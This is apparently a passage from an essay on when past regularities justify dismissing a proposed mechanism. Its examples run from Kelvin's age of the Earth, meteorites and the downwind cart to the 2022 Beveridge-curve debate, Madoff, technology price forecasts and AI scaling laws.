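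In 2015 Google began funding a new investigation of cold fusion, which involved about 30 researchers and cost about $10 million. Curtis Berlinguette and his colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no evidence of cold fusion in tests of palladium loaded with deuterium, metal powders heated in hydrogen, and metals exposed to a deuterium plasma. The very high deuterium concentrations that some proponents consider necessary were hard to reach, so the study did not exclude every version of the claim. The project also produced better instruments for measuring heat and new results on metals that absorb hydrogen.

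Berlinguette's group published a positive result in *Nature* in 2025, but from a different kind of experiment. They used an electric field to fire deuterium ions from a plasma into a palladium target, which causes some ordinary fusion. On the other side of the target, an electrochemical cell loaded the metal with more deuterium. Switching on the cell raised the fusion rate by about 15%, probably because the incoming ions had more deuterium to hit. So electrochemistry can affect how often nuclei fuse in a metal. But the result doesn't support the claim that a jar of heavy water can heat itself by fusion, because the apparatus used about 15 watts and produced about a billionth of a watt from fusion. It also relied on fast ions, and the researchers detected the fusion by counting neutrons, which were missing in 1989.

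The dismissal of Fleischmann and Pons's claim of excess heat has held up for more than 35 years. Dismissing the whole subject was less justified, since researchers could still learn something from fusion in metals even if it never produced useful amounts of heat.

### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

A dismissal can fail even when the law behind it is correct. Lord Kelvin and the critics of the downwind cart relied on laws that physicists still accept, but they made false assumptions about the Earth and the cart. No physical law supported the academicians who rejected meteorites.

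Many mid-nineteenth-century geologists believed that the Earth was almost unimaginably old. Charles Darwin thought that erosion in one part of southern England had taken about 300 million years. Kelvin objected in 1862 that the Earth is losing heat, so it cannot have stayed much as it is for an unlimited time. The geologist Charles Lyell had suggested that chemical reactions heated the interior and that the heat then reversed the reactions, in an endless cycle. Kelvin was right to reject this cycle, which he compared to a self-winding clock that its inventor expects to run for ever.

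He then calculated an age. He assumed that the Earth had begun as hot, solid rock at one temperature throughout and had cooled ever since by conduction. Rock near the surface cools first, so the temperature at first rises very steeply with depth and later more gently. If the rock started out hotter than the surface by T, the increase per metre of depth after a time t is

G = T / √(πκt), so t = T² / (πκG²)

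where κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. Kelvin took T as about 3,900°C, G as about 36°C per kilometre, from measurements in mines, and κ as about 37 square metres a year. The result was 98 million years. Because the data were uncertain, he allowed anything from 20 million to 400 million. By 1897 he preferred a figure between 20 and 40 million.

John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, thought it hopeless to look for a mistake in Kelvin's mathematics, but he took the geologists' evidence as a reason to doubt Kelvin's assumptions. In Kelvin's model, only about the outermost hundred kilometres have had time to cool noticeably, and the heat below is trapped. Perry pointed out in *Nature* in 1895 that if the interior is partly fluid, moving material can carry heat up from far below. The interior then keeps the bottom of the outer shell hot, and the steep rise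 in temperature with depth near the surface lasts much longer.

A simplified version shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that the whole interior is well mixed at Kelvin's starting temperature, under a solid shell 107 km thick, which gives the rise in temperature he used. If R is the Earth's radius and L the thickness of the shell, the interior's temperature falls by a factor of e, to about 37% of its starting value, in a time of

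RL / (3κ) ≈ 6 billion years

It would take more than 600 million years to fall by even a tenth. Temperatures in mines would hardly have changed in that time, so Kelvin could not have used them to tell a young Earth from an old one. Perry's calculations allowed ages of two or three billion years, and the accepted age today is about 4.5 billion. The Earth's mantle is mostly solid, but over millions of years it flows slowly and carries heat upward, much as Perry supposed.

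Kelvin wrote to Perry in December 1894 that perhaps he should have set his upper limit for the Earth's age at 4,000 million years instead of 400 million. But Kelvin kept his assumption and later argued for a much younger Earth.

Kelvin's ignorance of radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within, does not explain most of his error about the Earth's age, although people often say it does. As Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter explained in 2007, heat from deep radioactive rock in Kelvin's model could not have reached the surface in the time available, so only the outer layers matter. If radioactive elements in the crust supply a third of the heat that escapes, only two thirds of G is due to cooling. Since the age depends on 1/G², it rises by a factor of 9/4, to about 220 million years, which is still about twenty times too low. Radioactivity matters for the heat of the Earth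 as a whole, and it later gave geologists a way to date rocks. But Kelvin could have corrected most of his error in 1895, a year before anyone discovered radioactivity. His separate estimate of the Sun's age did fail because of an unknown source of energy, nuclear fusion.

### The cart that outruns the wind

Many people who know some physics say that a cart powered only by wind cannot travel directly downwind faster than the wind. When the cart reaches wind speed, the air is still relative to it, so there seems to be nothing left to push it. If it went any faster, it would face a headwind. When the aerodynamicist Rick Cavallaro asked online in 2006 whether such a cart was possible, some people told him he was describing a perpetual motion machine.

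The engineer Andrew Bauer had already built such a cart in 1969. In 2010 Cavallaro and his colleagues drove a larger one, the Blackbird, at about 2.8 times the wind speed, and the North American Land Sailing Association certified the run. The cart's wheels turn a large propeller, which pushes air backward. The wind does not turn the propeller as it would a windmill.

This sounds like a car that charges its own battery as it drives. The difference is that the ground and the air move past the cart at different speeds. Suppose that the wind blows at 10 metres per second and the cart travels at 20. The wheels take power from the ground by slowing the cart with a force of, say, 100 newtons. At 20 metres per second this gives 2,000 watts. The propeller moves through the air at only 10 metres per second. If it and the gears pass on 70% of the power, it pushes with

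1,400 watts ÷ 10 metres per second = 140 newtons

The cart therefore has a net forward push of 40 newtons and speeds up. Without wind, the propeller would move through the air at 20 metres per second and push with only 70 newtons. The cart would slow down, and the people who called it a perpetual motion machine would be right.

The energy comes from the wind. By pushing backward on the air with 140 newtons, the propeller slows it relative to the ground. This takes 1,400 watts from air moving at 10 metres per second. The cart gains 40 × 20 = 800 watts, and the other 600 go into friction and turbulence. Energy is conserved, and as in any windmill, its source is the difference in speed between the air and the ground. The critics had looked only at the air around the cart and left out the ground under it. Without drag, a cart with efficiency η can reach a speed of

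v = w / (1 − η)

where w is the speed of the wind. At 70% efficiency this is 3.3 times the speed of the wind, so the Blackbird's 2.8 is plausible.

Some physicists still doubted the measurements. In 2021 Alexander Kusenko, a professor at UCLA, bet $10,000 that the cart only appeared to beat the wind, for example because a gust had sped it up before the wind dropped. Gusts can be ruled out by testing a small model on a treadmill in a room with still air, where the moving belt is equivalent to a steady wind over still ground. If the model advances against the belt, it is going faster than that wind. Such models do advance, and Kusenko conceded the bet.

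### Stones from the sky

In September 1768 people near Lucé in north-western France heard a loud noise and found a hot stone that they said had fallen from the sky. The Academy of Sciences in Paris asked three of its members, including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, to examine a piece. They found that it contained iron, sulphur and a glassy earth. They concluded that the stone had probably not fallen, and that lightning had struck a rock already in the ground.

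The academicians did examine the stone, but they treated the witnesses' account of how it got there as something to explain away. They had some reason for this. Many supposed "thunderstones" in collections were prehistoric axes or fossils, and the reports often included other marvels. The stones also seemed to have no possible source, since rocks do not form in the air and most astronomers thought the space between the planets was empty. But none of these reasons was a physical law that ruled out falling stones, and the Academy's 1775 resolution against perpetual motion did not mention them.

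Some people nevertheless spoke as if there were such a law. After stones fell in Gascony in 1790, the mayor of a local town sent in a statement supported by about 300 witnesses. The physicist Pierre Bertholon published it, lamenting that a whole town could attest to something he considered physically impossible. He was in much the same position as Hume's Indian prince, with only the record of what people like him had seen.

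Better evidence came soon afterwards. In 1794 Ernst Chladni argued in a book that the stones came from space, and that accounts of falls from different countries and centuries agreed too well to be folk tales. In 1802 the English chemist Edward Howard reported that stones from several falls contained grains of iron mixed with nickel, which ordinary rocks lack. This was evidence of a common origin, and it did not depend on the witnesses' honesty.

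On 26 April 1803 about 3,000 stones fell near the town of L'Aigle in Normandy. The interior minister sent the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate. Biot began well away from the town and asked people along the way what they had seen and heard, so that he could compare accounts from witnesses who had not spoken to one another. He found nothing like the stones in local mineral collections or ironworks. The stones covered an ellipse about ten kilometres long, as one would expect if a single object had broken up in flight.

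Biot's report, which he read in Paris that July, convinced most of the remaining sceptics in France that stones fall from the sky. They accepted it without knowing the mechanism. Several of them, including Laplace, thought the stones might come from volcanoes on the Moon.

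## Economic regularities used to rule out mechanisms

Economists have no conservation law for growth or unemployment, so when they reject a mechanism before examining it, they usually rely on a stylized fact. Nicholas Kaldor, an economist at Cambridge, made the term popular in a paper published in 1961. He thought that a theorist should start from broad tendencies in the data and ignore the details, and he listed six such tendencies:

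- Output and output per worker grow at steady rates.
- Capital per worker keeps growing.
- The rate of profit on capital is steady.
- The ratio of capital to output is steady over long periods.
- Wages and profits take steady shares of income when investment is a steady share of output.
- Output per worker grows much faster in some countries than in others.

Kaldor used the list to reject neoclassical theories, which explain wages and profits by what an extra unit of labour or capital adds to output. He wrote that they could not plausibly explain any of these facts. But Robert Solow had already published a neoclassical growth model in 1956, and it produces the first five facts if technical progress has the same effect as adding workers. Textbooks now present Kaldor's list as a success for neoclassical theory.

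### The labour share of income

The steady division of income between wages and profits impressed economists most. John Maynard Keynes called it "a bit of a miracle" in 1939. But Robert Solow argued in 1958 that the shares for the whole economy were no steadier than one would expect if the shares in separate industries had moved independently and their movements had partly cancelled out.

On the usual official measure, workers in American businesses received 65.4% of the income those businesses produced in 1947 and still received 63.3% in 2000. Their share fell to 56.7% by 2016 and about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since the series began. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman reported in 2014 that the labour share had declined in 42 of the 59 countries for which they had at least 15 years of data. In 2000, an economist could have cited more than fifty years of American data to dismiss a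 forecast of a six-point drop, yet a drop of that size had occurred by 2016.

Some of the fall in labor's share of income may come from the way statisticians measure it. A self-employed plumber's earnings are partly pay for his work and partly a return on his van and tools, and statisticians have to guess the split. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin calculated in 2013 that about a third of the American decline came from the method statisticians used.

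A change in how statisticians treat software and research may matter even more. Suppose a company's income is $1,000, of which $640 goes to workers, and it also spends $60 on writing its own software. Statisticians used to treat the $60 as a running cost. They now count it as investment, which adds $60 to the company's output and to its profits. The labour share falls from 64% to 60.4%, although nobody's pay has changed. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng argued in 2020 that this change accounts for the entire decline in the American labour share. If they are right, whether Kaldor's fact still holds depends on whether statisticians count such spending as investment.

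### Vacancies and unemployment after 2022

The closest thing to a test of whether past economic data can justify dismissing a mechanism began in 2022. US inflation was at a forty-year high, and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates to bring it down. Employers had nearly 12 million vacancies, about two for every unemployed person. Federal Reserve officials hoped employers would respond to weaker demand by cutting vacancies instead of laying off workers.

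Economists discussed this hope in terms of the Beveridge curve, a graph of the vacancy rate against the unemployment rate. It slopes downward because in a boom employers advertise more jobs and fewer people are out of work. The curve is named after the British economist William Beveridge, though Christopher Dow and Leslie Dicks-Mireaux first drew it, in 1958. A boom or slump moves the economy along the curve. If it becomes harder to match workers with jobs, for instance because the new jobs are in different places, the whole curve shifts outward.

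In July 2022 Olivier Blanchard, Alex Domash and Lawrence Summers argued that it was unrealistic to hope that vacancies could fall substantially without a significant rise in unemployment. Summers and Domash (2022) wrote the following month that this had never happened. Money and Banking's *Can vacancies plunge without a significant rise of unemployment?*, a blog post from July 2022, found that every large fall in the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people since 1951 had come with a recession. It forecast that unemployment would rise by at least one percentage point and possibly more than two.

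The United States had eleven recessions between 1951 and 2022. If each counts as one case, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 13 chance that the next large fall in vacancies will come without a large rise in unemployment, and the 95% upper bound on that chance is about 24%. So the count alone made a large rise likely but left a real chance of avoiding one. Blanchard, Domash and Summers also relied on a model of how employers fill jobs.

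Andrew Figura, an economist at the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Waller, one of its governors, used a similar model to reach the opposite conclusion. In *What does the Beveridge curve tell us* (Figura and Waller, 2022), they started from the flow of people into and out of unemployment. Each month a fraction s of employed people lose or leave their jobs and become unemployed, and a fraction f of unemployed people find work. Unemployment is steady when the two flows are equal, so that s × (1 − U) = f × U, which gives

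U = s / (s + f)

How quickly people find work depends on the number of vacancies for each unemployed person:

f = μ × (V/U)^σ

Here V is the vacancy rate, μ measures how easily employers and workers suit each other, and σ measures how much extra vacancies help. Figura and Waller estimated σ at 0.3 from American data for 2009 to 2019. Because σ is well below 1, each extra vacancy helps less than the one before. When there are two vacancies for every job seeker, most additional ones stay empty, so employers can withdraw them without making it much harder to find work.

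If 1.1% of workers become unemployed each month, these estimates imply that a fall in the vacancy rate from 7% to 4.6% reduces the share of unemployed people who find work each month from about 35% to 29%. The unemployment rate rises by 0.6 percentage points as a result. A second fall of the same size, to 2.2%, would raise it by another 1.3 points.

On the model's account, unemployment rose more in earlier recessions because employers withdrew vacancies and laid people off at the same time, so the historical points on the graph show the two effects combined. If layoffs increase the flow into unemployment by 50%, as happened from 2007 to 2009, unemployment in the model rises by 3.2 percentage points instead of 0.6. Figura and Waller thought that layoffs need not rise this time, because a vacancy rate of 4.6% would still be high by past standards. Allowing for less favourable values of μ and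 σ, they predicted that unemployment would rise by about one point or less and stay below 5%. They admitted that this would be unprecedented, but the labour market of 2022 was also unprecedented.

Blanchard, Domash and Summers replied within three days. According to Central Banking's *Blanchard and Summers clash with Fed over soft landing*, they dismissed the idea as unfeasible. They had read the proposal, so they did not dismiss it without examination, but the historical record was a large part of their case.

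The outcome was much closer to what Figura and Waller expected. In the table, the vacancy rates for 2022, 2025 and 2026 come from *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026), and those for 2024 come from *Getting Closer* (Waller, 2024). The table gives Waller's prediction from a May 2022 speech as he recalled it in *Almost as Good as It Gets…But Will It Last?* (Waller, 2024). In *Revisiting the Phillips and Beveridge Curves*, Benigno and Eggertsson calculated the figures for Blanchard, Domash and Summers from a reconstruction of the three economists' curve. Those figures are for the point where the number of vacancies equals the number of unemployed people.

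| | Vacancy rate | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022, when vacancies peaked | 7.5% | 3.7% |
| Waller's prediction | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Blanchard, Domash and Summers's curve | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Mid-2024 | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| December 2025, when vacancies were lowest | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| October 2026 | 4.6% | 4.1% |

By the end of 2025 there were fewer vacancies than unemployed people, yet unemployment was well below 5.8%. Monthly layoffs stayed at around 1% of jobs, the condition Figura and Waller had set. Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, but Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the drop to people leaving the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year.

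Economists still disagree about why the pessimists were wrong. Figura and Waller (2024), in *What Does the Beveridge Curve Tell Us*, credit the mechanism they had proposed. Their curve implied that unemployment would rise by 0.6 percentage points by September 2023. It rose by only 0.2 points, probably because the flow into unemployment had fallen slightly. They found the same pattern in regions of the United States and in other rich countries where vacancies had surged, so it is less likely to be a fluke.

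However, Benigno and Eggertsson show that the prediction depended heavily on one number, how strongly hiring responds to vacancies. When they gave both models the same intermediate value, the forecasts were nearly identical and lay between the two originals. When they swapped the original values, the pessimists' model predicted a small rise in unemployment and Figura and Waller's predicted a large one. Published estimates vary so widely that both choices were reasonable in 2022. Past data also gave little sign of a steep section. The Kansas City Fed's *A slowdown in job vacancies is likely to coincide with higher unemployment* found that the relation looked like a straight line in every period, even when unemployment was low.

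Alternatively, the curve itself may have moved. Barlevy, Faberman and colleagues (2024), in *The Shifting Reasons*, attribute its latest shifts to changes in how eager workers were to switch jobs. Many vacancies in 2022 may have been for people who already had work, so employers could withdraw them without much effect on the unemployed. The St. Louis Fed's *A Hard or Soft Landing?* (2023) found that the ordinary curve favoured the pessimists, but that a curve including employed job seekers became very steep after 2021. Money and Banking had allowed for a shift of this kind, but saw no reason to expect one soon. If the curve did move, the pessimists could have been right about its slope but wrong to assume that it would stay where it was.

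Even the claim that there was no precedent depended on how one read the record. After the Second World War, the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people fell from 7 to 1, while unemployment rose only from 1.2% to 4%. Benigno and Eggertsson also count the Korean and Vietnam wars as cases in which vacancies fell with little change in unemployment. The pessimists included both wars too, but they also counted the recessions that began at about the time the ratio got back down to 1, which is where Benigno and Eggertsson stop counting.

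### More researchers but no faster growth

Charles Jones used a stylized fact more successfully in 1995, when he tested a theory of growth that Paul Romer had published five years earlier. In Romer's model, growth comes from researchers who discover new ideas, and each researcher discovers more when there are more existing ideas to build on. If A is the stock of ideas and R is the number of researchers, the number of new ideas per year is

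dA/dt = δ × R × A

where δ is a constant. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of ideas, δ × R. Doubling the number of researchers therefore doubles the growth rate and keeps it there.

The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States rose from less than 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in the late 1980s. If growth was 2% a year at the start, the equation implies about 10% a year by the end. But growth had not risen at all, and Jones found the same conflict in France, West Germany and Japan. He proposed a more general equation:

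dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^φ

Romer's version is the special case in which λ and φ are both 1. If φ is less than 1, the growth rate is δ × R^λ / A^(1−φ), so more researchers raise it but a larger stock of ideas lowers it. It stays constant when the two effects balance, which happens at

growth rate of ideas = λ × (growth rate of researchers) / (1 − φ)

For instance, if λ is 1 and the number of researchers grows 4% a year while the stock of ideas grows 2%, then φ is −1. Each time the stock doubles, a researcher finds new ideas half as fast.

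Steady growth alone would have been consistent with Romer's equation, which predicts it when the number of researchers is constant. So Jones had to read the model, work out what it implied and find a second set of data. That is more than an engineer does when she rejects a machine without looking inside. The equation was also meant to describe the decades his data covered, so its defenders could not argue that conditions had been different.

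Even so, Jones had excluded only one equation. By the end of the 1990s, Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and Peter Howitt had published models in which a larger economy makes more kinds of product and spreads its researchers across them, so the number of researchers per product can stay constant while the total rises fivefold. These models fit the data Jones used, and in some of them a government can still raise growth permanently by getting a larger share of people to do research.

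### Madoff's returns

Investors have a rule of thumb that high returns come with a risk of loss. Around 2000, Harry Markopolos, an employee of a Boston investment firm, was trying to design a product to compete with Bernard Madoff's fund. Madoff reported returns of roughly 1% a month, with only three losing months out of 87, although the stock market had fallen in about three months out of ten. Markopolos later said he suspected fraud within five minutes and needed about four more hours to prove it mathematically.

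In those four hours Markopolos examined the strategy Madoff said he used, which was to buy shares in large companies, buy options that would limit his losses if the market fell, and pay for them by selling options that gave away part of his gains if it rose. Such a portfolio avoids the worst months, but it still loses money in many months when the market falls a little. Madoff's results showed almost no connection with the market. Markopolos also found that the strategy would have required more options on the share index than existed on the exchange where Madoff supposedly bought them.

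Markopolos still considered another explanation. Madoff also ran a large stockbroking business, and he might have been making real profits by illegally trading ahead of his customers' orders. The rule about risk could not exclude this, because the returns would have come from a source outside the stated strategy. By 2005 Markopolos thought it much more likely that Madoff was paying old investors with new investors' money. He sent several warnings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, but it never checked whether the trades had taken place. Madoff confessed in December 2008, when his clients' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist.

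If Markopolos had stopped after five minutes, he would have been right about Madoff, but the same rule would have misled him about the Medallion Fund. The fund, which the mathematician Jim Simons founded, earned an average of about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to the journalist Gregory Zuckerman, and its profits were real. Returns that look too good are a strong reason to check the trades, but weaker evidence about what the check will find.

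### House prices that never fell

Before 2008, many bankers and officials believed that American house prices could fall in some cities but not in the country as a whole. In July 2005 Ben Bernanke, who soon became chairman of the Federal Reserve, was asked about a nationwide fall and replied, "We've never had a decline in house prices on a nationwide basis." This was roughly true of the period since the Second World War, but average prices had fallen by something like 30% in the 1920s and early 1930s. They fell again, by about 27%, between 2006 and 2012.

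Banks had built securities whose safety depended on this belief. Suppose a bond is backed by 100 mortgages in different cities and loses money only if more than 15 borrowers default. If each borrower independently has a 5% chance of defaulting, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 27,000. If there is also a 5% chance that prices fall everywhere and raise each borrower's chance of defaulting to 20%, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 23, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the national pattern fails. Ord and colleagues described the same effect in safety reports.

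In August 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers gave a 5% probability to a "meltdown" in which house prices fell by 5% a year for three years. They calculated that a typical pool of risky mortgages would then lose about 17% of its value. Kristopher Gerardi and his colleagues, who later studied such reports, concluded that analysts had understood what a fall in prices would do but had thought it very unlikely.

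Lenders also weakened the pattern by relying on it, as in Lucas's argument about the Phillips curve. If prices never fall, a bank can lend to someone with no deposit and an uncertain income, because it can always recover its money by selling the house. Such loans helped push prices up, and they left many borrowers owing more than their houses were worth when prices fell. The postwar record came mostly from years when lenders had been more careful, so it was a poor guide to what would happen once they became less careful.

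### How much an economic record can exclude

Economic records often contain fewer independent observations than their length suggests. The record of house prices covered about sixty years, but the houses all shared one financial system, and hardly any of those years tested it severely. The Beveridge curve had hundreds of monthly points but covered only eleven recessions. Such records can justify calling an outcome unlikely, but they can't justify a probability of one in a million without a reason to think that the causes are fixed.

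Economic regularities are most useful against a mechanism that should already have been at work. Romer's equation had definite implications for the years from 1950 to the 1980s, and Madoff said he was trading in a market whose prices anyone could look up. A past record is much weaker evidence against a mechanism when its proponent can name a relevant condition that the record does not cover, such as two vacancies for every unemployed person or millions of loans without a deposit. In 2022, Figura and Waller could also explain why the high ratio of vacancies to unemployed people mattered and why unemployment had risen so much when vacancies fell in the past.

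Examining a proposed mechanism also usually takes little time. Figura and Waller's note can be read in less than an hour, and one percentage point of American unemployment is more than 1.6 million people. Even an economist who gave the note's argument only a 1 in 13 chance of being right, as the count of recessions suggested, had good reason to read it before advising the Federal Reserve.

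## How often technology and machine-learning trends break

Technologists have price records for dozens of products, from transistors to beer, while economists who study American growth have only one economy to learn from. Technologists can therefore pick a past date, extend each product's price trend from there, and see how far off the forecast would have been.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well past price trends predicted later prices for 53 technologies. They took six years of prices for each technology, assumed that the average yearly change would continue, and forecast the price up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this from every possible starting year and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the real prices.

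In their simplest model, the logarithm of the price changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. If K is the typical size of a shock, m the number of yearly changes on record and τ the number of years ahead, the typical error in the logarithm of the price is

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

apart from a correction that matters only for short records. The τ comes from future shocks. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend itself, and it becomes the larger of the two once the forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back.

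In 2013 solar panels cost $0.82 per watt, after prices had fallen by about 10% a year for 33 years. Continuing that trend gives a price of about $0.15 in 2030. For a forecast 17 years ahead (τ = 17) from 33 years of data (m = 33), with year-to-year volatility K = 0.15, the typical error is 0.76 in log price, so the real price could easily be twice or half the forecast. The formula gives a 1.3% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. But Farmer and Lafond found that real squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies, because good years tend to follow good years. Correcting for this raises the chance to 5%. A steep fall lasting 33 years is a good reason to expect a further fall, but it leaves far more doubt than a law of physics would.

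The test may also make extrapolation look slightly more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly become cheaper, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. They made that choice using the whole record, which nobody forecasting from an early date would have had. Some of the remaining records contain clear changes of trend, but these were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts.

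Time does not itself lower prices, so a variable closer to the cause might predict them better. Wright's law relates a product's price to the total number of units ever made, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on Wright's law with forecasts based on time and found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. When one method was badly wrong, the other usually was too.

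### Solar power

More detailed forecasts of solar power's cost did worse than the straight line. In 2022 Rupert Way, Matthew Ives, Penny Mealy and Doyne Farmer collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from models that represent the energy system and the economy in detail. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. Extending the earlier price decline of about 10% a year would have come closer than any of the models. Many modellers had built in a minimum price, and real prices fell below it.

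Solar panel prices fell even further than the straight-line forecast. By 2024 Chinese factories were selling panels for roughly $0.10 per watt, while Farmer and Lafond's method gives a middle forecast of $0.27 for that year.

Extrapolation did much worse on the amount of solar energy. Farmer and Lafond noted that if the trend at the time continued, solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels generate 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2024 panels supplied about 7% of electricity, which is itself about a fifth of the energy people use. The agency's scenario now looks too slow, but the extrapolation was far too fast. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential path. A price can keep halving for a long time, but solar's share of energy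 has to stop growing exponentially before it reaches 100%.

### Jumps and changes of pace

A technology sometimes leaps far ahead of its trend, and average errors do not show how often this happens. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for such leaps in 38 trends, including the height of the tallest building and the speed of a message across the Atlantic, and measured each leap in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by two units a year and a new invention raised it by 200 units in five years, that was 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

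| Size of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 |
| 100 years or more, and clearly outside the earlier trend | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last row. One event was the invention of nuclear weapons, a jump of about 7,000 years. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

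The researchers picked trends in which they expected to find jumps, so 12 out of 38 is a rough upper limit for technology in general. On average, a trend had about one chance in 1,000 per year of a clear jump of a century or more. Long ancient periods with few data points lower that figure. Of the new data points, 1.4% were jumps of this kind. The survey included two AI trends, the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest, and neither had a jump of even ten years.

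Sharp changes of pace were more common. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, a summary of the same research, Grace (2020) counted 15 of 38 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once. In 14 of the 15, such a change coincided with a jump. The brightest artificial lights, for example, improved by about 0.5% a year until the 1940s and then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, someone who sees a technology jump ahead of its trend should expect further fast progress, not a return to the old pace.

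### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They measured each model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in text it has not seen. When they used computing power C efficiently, the loss L followed a power law:

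L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant. The relation held while C varied more than ten-million-fold. Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much. Kaplan and his colleagues pointed out that the formula must eventually fail, because it would take the loss to zero and nobody can predict text perfectly.

They also drew a practical conclusion. A developer with ten times as much computing power should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Other companies followed this advice. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They fitted a different formula:

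L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens of training text, and 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large both became. DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which gives

1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993

Most of the avoidable loss came from a shortage of text. Hoffmann's team then used a similar amount of computing power to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

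1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test, although it was a quarter of the size.

This revision left the smooth fall in loss intact but overturned the advice about how to allocate computing power. Later researchers traced most of the disagreement to the way Kaplan's team had counted parameters and tuned its smallest models. These choices distorted the slope, and the error grew the further anyone extended the line. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of the Chinchilla data and found that the formula's published constants fitted it badly, although better constants still favoured growing the model and the text together.

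A scaling law also describes models built in one way, and developers keep finding better ways. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of public model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. By 2025, better text improved results as much as using 12.0 times the computing power would have, and better designs as much as using 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 could match a 2019 result with about 1/44 of the computing power. The models were very small, trained with less than 1/50,000 of the computing power used for Chinchilla, so the figures may differ for large models. But someone in 2019 who used a scaling law to predict how much computing power a given performance would need in 2025 would probably have overestimated it many times over.

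### From loss to performance

People care more about what a model can do than about its loss, but capabilities are harder to extrapolate. If a sum has a ten-digit answer and the model gets each digit right 80% of the time, it gets the whole answer right about 11% of the time. If its accuracy per digit rises to 95%, it gets about 60% of the answers right. Steady improvement on each digit therefore looks like a sudden leap when only complete answers are scored.

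Researchers disagree about how predictable such effects are. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data in 2025 and found that performance on particular tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Small changes in the set-up, such as using a different text to measure the loss, could change the pattern completely. Later that year Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple reported that a simple power law could predict accuracy on several popular tests directly from the amount of training, for models with up to 17 billion parameters. They kept the ratio of text to parameters fixed and used a single training recipe, so their result is evidence about larger models of the same kind.

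Two models with the same loss after the main stage of training can perform differently because of how they are trained afterward. In the main stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, to teach it to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss. On a measure of general capability, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o scored 127, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

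Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress of this kind a chart of loss would miss. It found that among downloadable models with equal loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did for the best downloadable models overall. The uncertainty is wide, from 35% to 75%, and Ivanov doubts that the result would necessarily carry over to the leading companies' private models.

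Whether a trend seems to have broken can also depend on the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. On the fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions.

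### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published the best-known trend in AI performance in March 2025. Its researchers timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, that took from a few seconds to many hours. For each model, they fitted a curve of success rate against the time people needed, then found the task length at which the model succeeded half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, that length was 4 hours and 50 minutes. This is how long the tasks take a person, and the model might need much less time. The METR researcher David Rein discusses what such figures mean in AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview.

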